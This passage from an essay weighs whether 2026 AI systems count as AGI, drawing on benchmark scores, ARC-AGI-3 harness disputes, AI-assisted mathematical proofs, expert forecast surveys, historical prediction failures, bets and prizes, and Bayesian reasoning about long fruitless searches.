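| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text-only command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
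| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 41.4% |

These scores are not percentages of human ability, because some of the tests would defeat most people. They show that excelling at mathematics does not automatically make a model good at office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with roughly 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model still fails more than a quarter of the tasks.

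The Society also warns against adding together the abilities of different systems. Waymo publishes comparisons of its driverless cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, but Astra does not drive those cars. A large company made up entirely of specialists can do many things that none of them could do alone. One can reasonably ask whether a collection of AI systems could count as one general intelligence, but Brockman and Huang were talking about a single model.

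### One model, two scores

OpenAI's most advertised result was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes. To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

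Every leading AI system scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, according to Buntz (2026) in the magazine R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two models from that spring, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. About six months later, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

Both scores are genuine. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's model. Between requests, this harness keeps only the notes that the model selected to carry forward. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Using the standard harness is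 a bit like playing a chess game in which a new player of equal skill takes over after each move and relies on the last player's notes.

Memory affected Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with extra reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster.

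OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it because the model lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports better results when the model kept its reasoning. ARC Prize defended a common set-up as the only fair way to compare companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that set-up.

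Each side is right about a different question. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. But deciding what to write down is also a mental skill, and the standard harness shows that Astra was much less good at it. By November other companies' models had similar gaps. The following scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

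| Model | Standard harness | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Good software can also make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tries short sequences of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard, though its games may not have been the ones that Astra played.

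ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Walsh similarly points out that the test measures how well a system adapts to something new and leaves out the rest of human intelligence. Results on the older ARC-AGI-2, which consists of visual puzzles, show that a model can score fairly well without having broad abilities. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, scored 35.69%. The leading models of spring 2025 scored in the low single digits, yet they could converse, write programs and translate, which nobody would expect of such a small puzzle-solving model.

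The ARC Prize foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Replacing each test as machines master it follows from the foundation's definition of AGI. Under that definition, AGI is achieved when nobody can find a skill that people learn more efficiently than machines, so the foundation has to keep looking for one.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence of new ability in the autumn came from research mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The AGI Society points out that an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof, and that Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could check. Only Astra's help with this later step is therefore evidence about the model that Brockman and Huang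 called AGI.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day. Because Alpöge and Claude shared the work, the result does not show that Claude would have found the proof alone.

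There is also a dispute over how much of the Navier–Stokes solution was OpenAI's own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute concerns how original the AI's work was, not whether the proof is correct.

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check whether an answer is correct. If a system has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one in 10,000 attempts, and a computer can then identify it. A system that writes 10,000 business plans may also produce a few excellent ones, but no program can reliably identify them. This is why Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified, and why success in proving theorems is a poor predictor of success in running a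 shop.

### Guessing, long jobs and physical work

Some AI systems still often guess when they should admit that they do not know. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. At that rate, a model that got 60 of 100 questions right would give about 24 wrong answers and admit ignorance only about 16 times. In October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 but 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. No single system yet combines the best abilities of the leading models. Argon had the lowest standard score in the ARC-AGI-3 table above, while GPT-6.2 had the highest score with an adapter.

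Long unsupervised work is another weak point. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate was good enough, but only for about 70 minutes if the rate had to be 80%. A common way to model such figures is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the length at which the chance is 50%, and *k* sets how quickly it falls. The two figures give *h* = 12 hours and *k* ≈ 0.6. The formula then implies about five minutes at 95% reliability and 20 seconds at 99%. Those last two numbers stretch the formula well beyond the data, and faulty test questions may exaggerate the drop. Still, an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time will find the system much less useful than one who can check it and try again.

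Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved requests for leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. None of these decisions required expert knowledge, so the mistakes are better evidence of the AI's limits than the loss itself. One failure proves little, because many people also lose money on new shops.

A person running a shop would normally learn from such mistakes. Astra invented a compact notation for tracking objects and rules in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but according to Huxiu it could not carry the notation from one task to the next. External files can supply some of the missing memory, as Frieder's system shows, but it is much less clear whether they can replace years of experience in a job.

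All of Astra's scores in the AGI Society's list come from work on a computer, so they don't measure whether it could control a robot well enough to pass the coffee test. This omission would not matter under DeepMind's levels, which exclude physical tasks, but could matter a great deal under OpenAI's definition if "economically valuable work" includes nursing, building and cleaning.

### What the results settle

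The results refute some specific claims about what machines could never do. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to *originate* anything", and people have since said the same of computers in general. A proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years is an original result by any ordinary standard, even though a person guided part of the search. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more trial and error than people to master something unfamiliar, but with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

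Researchers who accept the same test scores can still disagree about whether a system is generally intelligent, partly because some object to how it gets its results. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, does not think today's systems qualify, since a truly intelligent one would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, thinks Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and lacks a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, by contrast, separates how general a system is from how good it is, and argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were clumsy but could attempt almost anything.

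Current AI systems match people on many mental tasks, so they are AGI if that is all the term requires. Their failures at long jobs and their habit of guessing show that they do not yet meet the stricter definition, which requires human-level performance on all mental tasks. A single failure can rule a system out under that definition, but confirming that a system meets it is hard because nobody can test every task. Researchers could instead test a random sample. If a system matched people on all of 300 randomly drawn tasks, they could be about 95% confident that it would fall short on fewer than 1% of the rest. But they would first need a list of human mental tasks to draw from, and people who disagree about the definition of AGI would also disagree about what belongs on the list.

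## What experts have forecast and how past forecasts turned out

AI researchers have answered many surveys about when machines will match people. Because researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that AGI exists. Specialists in ageing and molecular nanotechnology have answered few surveys, so the best expert judgement on radical life extension and nanotechnology comes from published critiques and review panels. Past forecasts about all three goals give some idea of how far to trust the new ones.

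### When AI researchers expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

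The 50% chance of agreement by 2050 applies only if the panel agrees by 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who shared all the median expert's views would therefore put the overall chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach even odds only in about 2057. The 20% chance of no agreement by 2100 includes the possibility that AGI is impossible, but also that it arrives after 2100, that it costs too much, or that the panel cannot agree even though such a system exists.

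Earlier surveys did let people answer "never". In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked 170 people, most of them AI researchers, when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought this 10%, 50% and 90% likely, or answered "never". The median years for 50% and 90% were 2040 and 2075. About 1% answered "never" for the 10% level, 4% for the 50% level and 16.5% for the 90% level. The 16.5% includes anyone who thought there was more than a one in ten chance of failure. Only about 1% thought the chance of success would stay below 10% however long people tried.

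In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the main American association of AI researchers. BioEdge (2025) reports that about 25% thought superintelligence would never happen. Müller and Bostrom found a lower share, but Etzioni's survey concerned machines far more intelligent than people, which someone could rule out while still expecting AGI. One respondent thought superintelligence would happen, but probably not for centuries.

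The largest surveys provide no comparable figure. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four of them, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Respondents estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. As a group, they thought this 50% likely by 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*. AI Impacts combines the answers by fitting a gamma distribution to them. This curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so the combined forecast gives "never" no weight, whatever respondents think. Since no series has repeated a question about "never", nobody knows whether the belief that machines will never reach this level has become rarer. It has probably been a minority view among AI researchers since at least 2012.

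The dates also depend heavily on wording. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could beat people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do every job, so the second date should not be much later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests many respondents had not worked out a consistent view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. It also reports that 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted in 2023 took part. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia tended to expect advanced AI sooner and were less likely to respond, which would make the combined forecast slightly too late.

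AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, included another survey, a poll of 475 researchers. TechSpot reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models as some people assume. People also often misread the result as showing that most experts consider AGI unrealistic, but a researcher could doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI and still expect someone to invent a method that does.

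Teun van der Weij, an AI safety researcher, notes that 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies, and that 77% prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. That last figure reflects what respondents wanted, not what they thought possible. The forecast made by the 76% will be hard to score even if AGI arrives, because companies keep adding new training methods and no one specified in advance which changes would still count as scaling.

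### Panels on ageing and molecular manufacturing

In 2005, 28 scientists published a critique of SENS, de Grey's plan to repair the damage that ageing causes, in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They objected that none of its proposed treatments had ever extended the life of any organism. They also wrote that the idea that SENS would make old people young within our lifetimes was "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists. The objection about treatments is now out of date, because destroying worn-out cells lengthened the lives of the Mayo Clinic's mice, but the one about making old people young has held up so far. Neither objection rules out slowing ageing, which several of the 28 had spent their careers trying to do.

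The magazine *Technology Review* then offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was so wrong that it did not deserve learned debate. A foundation that de Grey had co-founded put up half the money. In July 2006 the five judges, who included the geneticist Craig Venter, decided that none of the three eligible entries had succeeded. The magazine still paid its half to Preston Estep and colleagues for the best-argued entry. One judge, the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, added that supporters of SENS had not made a compelling case for it either. The terms favoured de Grey, because SENS could deserve debate and still have little chance of working.

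In 2024, Vadim Gladyshev and colleagues reported a survey of about 100 people at a scientific conference on ageing. The respondents did not agree on what ageing is, what causes it, when it begins or what would count as rejuvenation. Some thought it starts before birth and others that it starts in adulthood. Averaging these specialists' forecasts of a cure would therefore combine dates for different events. The disagreement need not prevent a treatment, though. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

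The US National Research Council published the most authoritative review of molecular nanotechnology in 2006, after Congress asked for a study of whether molecular-scale manufacturing was feasible. The panel accepted that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of chemical reactions, error rates, speeds and energy efficiencies they would eventually attain, or which research would lead to the best systems. It recommended funding researchers who could link their models to experiments.

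The panel neither supported Smalley's "never" nor treated the calculations in *Nanosystems* as a forecast of what engineers would build. It was right about what was missing, since nobody in 2006 had figures like CBN's success rates for placing carbon. About a decade later, Open Philanthropy still found little consensus, but it relied on reading and interviews. No one seems to have polled chemists on the scale of the AI surveys, and if only a few specialists have studied the question closely, such a poll would mostly record the impressions of people who haven't.

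### Systematic scores for old forecasts

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a survey of experts that covered two of the three goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The median forecasts were 1990 for a machine that could understand a standard IQ test printed in English and score above 150, and 2050 for chemical control of ageing that would extend life by 50 years.

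No machine came close to meeting the panel's first forecast by 1990. Computers could not handle such a range of questions in ordinary English until language models appeared some 30 years later. The experts were right that it could be done but badly wrong about the date. Nobody can judge the forecast about ageing until 2050, but the panel expected the machine long before the treatment, and that order has held so far.

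In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a group of judges score the list and reported the results in 2002. The judges considered fewer than half of the forecasts both correct and on time. In computing and communications the figure was about 80%, far higher than in the other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the steady fall in the cost of electronic components throughout the period, which made many predicted products affordable.

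One of the 100 items combined a substantial increase in life expectancy, postponement of ageing and limited rejuvenation. American life expectancy rose by about six years between 1967 and 2000, but no treatment postponed ageing or rejuvenated people. A generous judge could count the forecast as partly correct, though longer life expectancy was its least ambitious part. Albright's result also gives some reason to trust forecasts about AI more than forecasts about ageing or assemblers, because AI can draw on cheaper computing, while biologists and chemists have no comparable trend to extend. But cheaper components made better computers easy to predict, and predictions about machine intelligence from the same period were much less accurate.

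In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and then-current predictions resembled those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it.

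Predicting AI in about 20 years is convenient for a forecaster because the date is near enough to be interesting and far enough away to avoid early embarrassment. Selection could also produce the cluster of predictions around 20 years, since people who expect AI in 300 years have little reason to publish a date. The cluster is good evidence that experts had no reliable method, but it doesn't show that AGI is always 20 years away. A prediction of this type made in 2008 points to between 2023 and 2033, and it could still prove correct even if its reasoning was no better than that of predictions made in 1965.

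### Failed denials and failed promises

Most people know old forecasts through a few famous mistakes. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken claims that a technology was impossible into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the vital fact is still undiscovered, and the forecaster does not allow for the possibility that it exists.

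Clarke's example of a failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued in the early 1900s that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 in a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine, all of which Newcomb knew about. The physicist Ernest Rutherford is an example of a failure of imagination, having dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. He was right about the reactions he knew, which used more energy than they released. But chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

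In 2008, Aaronson thought human-level AI was probably many centuries away. His mistake looks more like Rutherford's than Newcomb's, because Aaronson could not have known how much neural networks would improve just by being made larger. Clarke concluded that when a distinguished elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke's own chart of the future placed both human immortality and machines more intelligent than people late in the twenty-first century.

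The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists dozens of failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon and Newell were wrong about the date but right that a computer could do it, and anyone who took the missed 1968 deadline as proof that computers could not master chess made a worse mistake than they did.

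Forecasts of nanotechnology have missed their dates too. In 1995 the magazine *Wired* asked five researchers when the first molecular assembler would appear, and their answers averaged 2011. Drexler, who had told Senator Gore that he could not calculate how fast research would go, said 2015. Smalley gave the earliest date, 2000, perhaps because he understood the term loosely. By 2001 his answer was "never". In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expected that by 2019 factories would be starting to use microscopic machines that were built to molecular precision and moved under their own control, but no such machines existed then or exist now.

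These stories are useful as warnings, but they cannot show how often experts are wrong, because nobody recorded the forecasts that went right with the same care. Suppose that experts' denials are wrong only 5% of the time, and that people remember half of the mistaken denials but only one in 200 of the correct ones. The share of remembered denials that were mistaken is then

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 84%

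Someone who read a book of experts' mistaken claims that an invention was impossible would conclude that experts are usually wrong, when they are right 19 times out of 20. Such books leave out the thousands of people who correctly told inventors that their perpetual-motion machines would not work.

A promise with a date fails if the date passes without the promised result, but a claim that something will "never" happen can only be settled by being proved wrong. A list of settled denials therefore contains only failures.

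Modern collections have similar problems. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions accepts only forecasts that have failed or are still open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also records successes, but it covers only what it calls the loudest predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Even if the five were a random sample of loud predictions, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The failures include AI executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. In a simple tally, a forecast that comes true a year late counts the same as one that is wrong by decades.

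### Recent forecasts about AI

A better way to judge forecasters is to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, ask everybody the same ones and score them all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* did this with 38 questions from a tournament held in 2022. Both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters had underestimated them more.

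Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reached a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared several groups' predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress, and AI experts somewhat too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

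The table combines some of Todd's examples with results from two other sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts for 2025.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
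| Hard mathematics test, FrontierMath (Todd, 2025) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (experts, late 2025) | 14% in 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Operating a computer, OSWorld (forecasts scored by Epoch AI) | 60% in 2025 | 72.6% |
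| FrontierMath (forecasts scored by Epoch AI) | 40% in 2025 | 40.7% |

The first row shows the biggest error. Todd was one of the more optimistic forecasters, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. These problems are seven questions, including Navier–Stokes, for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000. Experts had also disagreed sharply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of those surveyed in 2025 put the chance of AI solving one of the problems by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%.

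Todd attributes the error partly to how people read test scores. He argues that on many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a model go from 2% to 4% in six months may expect it to reach 6% in the next six, when the same rate of progress would take it to 8%. Todd also says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the fast progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued.

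Epoch AI's results suggest that the failure was less general than Todd's title implies. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most of the other tests. It was far too low only on a test of hacking skills, where the best model scored 82% against an expected 62%. However, these forecasts covered no more than a year, and people who can predict a trend reasonably well over a year may still badly underestimate where it will lead.

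Todd's comparison also covers only one field during an unusually fast period. If AI had stalled in 2025, most of the same forecasts would have been too optimistic at the same time, so a dozen errors in the same direction are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they seem. Forecasters did better on the economy, where Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or total output by now.

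None of these predictions was about AGI itself, and as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, no expert has a track record of predicting that. Still, they give some reason to suspect that the 2026 panel's median year of 2050 is too late. The panellists answered before the autumn's mathematical results and were already revising their views. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than the experts had.

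### Bets and prizes

The best-known bet on ageing began in 2000, when Steven Austad suggested that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive and Jay Olshansky disagreed. Each put $150 into a fund, and in 2016 they doubled their stakes. Austad's heirs will collect the money if, by 2150, someone has reached a documented age of 150 and is lucid enough to hold a simple conversation. Otherwise, Olshansky's heirs will collect it.

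The two men disagree about the bet even though both signed the 2005 critique of SENS, which rejected de Grey's programme. The outcome depends almost entirely on new medicine, because if the yearly risk of death stays at the 47.5% that Barbi and colleagues measured, a person of 105 has about a one in four trillion chance of reaching 150. But Austad needs only one such person to win, and one exceptional survivor would not mean that most people could live that long.

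The two men hoped the original $300 would grow to about $500 million, which would take a return of 10% a year for 150 years. At 5% it would grow to about $450,000. Because the stakes are equal, the bet shows only that Austad thinks the chance is above 50% and Olshansky thinks it is below. Their estimates could be 55% and 45%, or 99% and 1%.

The XPRIZE Healthspan competition, launched in 2023 with $101 million, will have a result much sooner. To win, a team must develop a treatment that takes a year or less and restores at least ten years' worth of muscle, brain and immune function in older people. A team could win by 2030 without showing that anyone lives longer, so a win would support the weak version of life extension more than the strong one.

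Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 in 2002 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people, with two hours for each interview. This test is far harder than the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 passed for a person, because a judge has time to return to earlier answers and check that they are consistent. Even if Kurzweil wins, few researchers would now accept the result as proof of AGI.

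In 1996 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, offered the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize for two devices. One is a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and can make 1,000 movements a second for a minute, each accurate to a tenth of a nanometre. The other is a calculator that fits inside a cube 50 nanometres wide and adds two eight-digit binary numbers. No one has claimed the prize. CBN's silicon probe can position itself accurately enough to place carbon atoms, but it is about 200 micrometres tall, 2,000 times the permitted size, and needs a much larger microscope to move it.

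The detailed rules reflect a lesson from Feynman's own prize. In 1959 he offered $1,000 for a working electric motor that would fit inside a cube 1/64 of an inch wide, hoping it would require a new way of making small things. The engineer William McLellan built one within a year using tweezers and a microscope, and Feynman paid him the prize.

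## How belief should change with years of failure or with progress elsewhere

A run of failures can lower the chance that a search will ever succeed and still raise the chance that the next step will. The Feynman Grand Prize, for example, has gone unclaimed for 30 years. A sceptic may take this as evidence that nobody can build the devices, while a supporter may take it as a sign that success is getting closer, and both can be right.

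### A letter that may not be in the desk

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens several drawers and finds nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

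Let *L*₀ be the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, *n* the number of drawers and *i* the number already searched. The searcher may have found nothing because the letter is elsewhere, which has probability 1 − *L*₀, or because it is in a drawer that is still closed, which has probability *L*₀(*n* − *i*)/*n*. Dividing the probability of a closed drawer by the sum of both gives the chance that the letter is in the desk:

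*L*ᵢ = *L*₀(*n* − *i*)/(*n* − *iL*₀)

The *n* − *i* closed drawers share this chance equally, so the chance that the letter is in the next one is

*S*ᵢ = *L*₀/(*n* − *iL*₀)

The same formulas apply to a technology if decades replace drawers. Suppose, for illustration, that a goal has an 80% chance of being reachable and that, if it is, success is equally likely in each of ten decades.

| Decades without success | Chance of eventual success | Chance of success in the next decade |
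|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% |
| 1 | 78% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 7 | 55% | 18% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% |

These figures follow from treating the 20% chance of "never" as two and a half extra decades, which, added to the original ten, make 12.5 equal shares of probability. Each decade without success removes one share. After five such decades, 7.5 shares remain. Five of them represent eventual success (67%), including one for success in the next decade (13%).

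Few people find this intuitive. Of the 61 students in the main experiment, only 12 gave answers in which the chance for the desk fell while the chance for the next drawer rose, and none worked out the right percentages. About two thirds of the answers kept one of the two chances fixed. In a debate about technology, the corresponding mistakes are to keep the overall chance at 80% after decades of failure, or to keep the chance for each new decade at 8%.

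Continuing a search can be worthwhile even as success looks less likely. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher with several possible projects, only one of which might succeed. If the search is worth starting at all, the researcher's best plan is to continue until a project succeeds, even though none may.

### Searches without a deadline

The chance for the next decade rises in the table only because success has to come within ten decades or not at all. Nobody knows of such a deadline for AGI, life extension or assemblers. Falk and colleagues describe a search without one, in which an absent-minded professor forgets which drawers she has opened and may open the same one again. The chance that the letter is in the desk is then

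*L*′ᵢ = *L*₀(1 − 1/*n*)^*i* / [*L*₀(1 − 1/*n*)^*i* + 1 − *L*₀]

and the chance of finding it on the next try is *L*′ᵢ/*n*. If a reachable goal has a 10% chance of success in every decade, five barren decades lower the chance of eventual success from 80% to 70%, and the chance for the next decade also falls, from 8% to 7%. After 20 barren decades the figures are 33% and 3%.

Real research is somewhere between these two searches. Scientists rule out methods that fail, but they have no complete list of methods to try. Failure alone does not show that few possibilities remain, so the supporter who feels that success must be getting closer needs evidence of progress.

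The amount of effort matters too, because a hurried searcher can miss a letter that is in the drawer. If each search had only a 10% chance of finding a letter that was there, searching five of the ten drawers without finding it would lower the chance that the letter is in the desk only from 80% to 79%.

### Forty years after *Engines of Creation*

Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and no one has built an assembler in the four decades since. The table shows how someone who started with an 80% estimate should have revised it, depending on their other assumptions.

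| Assumptions | Chance of eventual success | Chance in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Success within ten decades or never, full effort | 71% | 12% |
| No deadline, 10% chance per decade, full effort | 72% | 7% |
| Success within ten decades or never, a tenth of full effort | 79% | 8% if effort becomes full, under 1% if not |
| Success within five decades or never, full effort | 44% | 44% |

The assumption of low effort seems closest to the truth, since little of the money for nanotechnology went to anything like assemblers. If so, forty years without an assembler is hardly any evidence that assemblers are impossible. It is much stronger evidence against predictions of quick success, such as those researchers gave *Wired* in 1995.

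A sceptic could answer that effort was low because chemists and funders judged the idea hopeless. Their judgement is evidence, but it should affect the initial 80%. Anyone who has already lowered that figure because of Smalley's or Jones's objections would count those objections twice by lowering it again because they convinced funders.

The formulas also count only complete success, so they ignore CBN's recent placement of carbon atoms. If such a result is twice as likely when assemblers are feasible as when they are not, it doubles the odds that they are feasible, raising the probability from 79% to about 88%. The factor of two is only a guess, but the example shows that one informative experiment can matter more than decades in which few people tried.

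### Counting the years of AI research

Researchers have put far more effort into AGI and have tried to work out what the long wait for it implies. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon compared each year of research to tossing a coin of unknown bias. If AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance of not seeing it in 56 years would be only 0.3%. If the yearly chance were 1%, that figure would be 57%, and if AI were impossible, 100%. A long wait is therefore strong evidence against rapid success, but only weak evidence that AI is impossible rather than slow to arrive.

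Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed this approach in detail for Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much work researchers were doing and that no one had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

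He started with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every possible yearly chance of success is equally plausible at first, the chance of success in the next year after *N* failed years is 1/(*N* + 2). With 64 failed years, this gives 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the rule would also have given unreasonably high chances of AGI when research began: 50% in the first year and 91% within ten.

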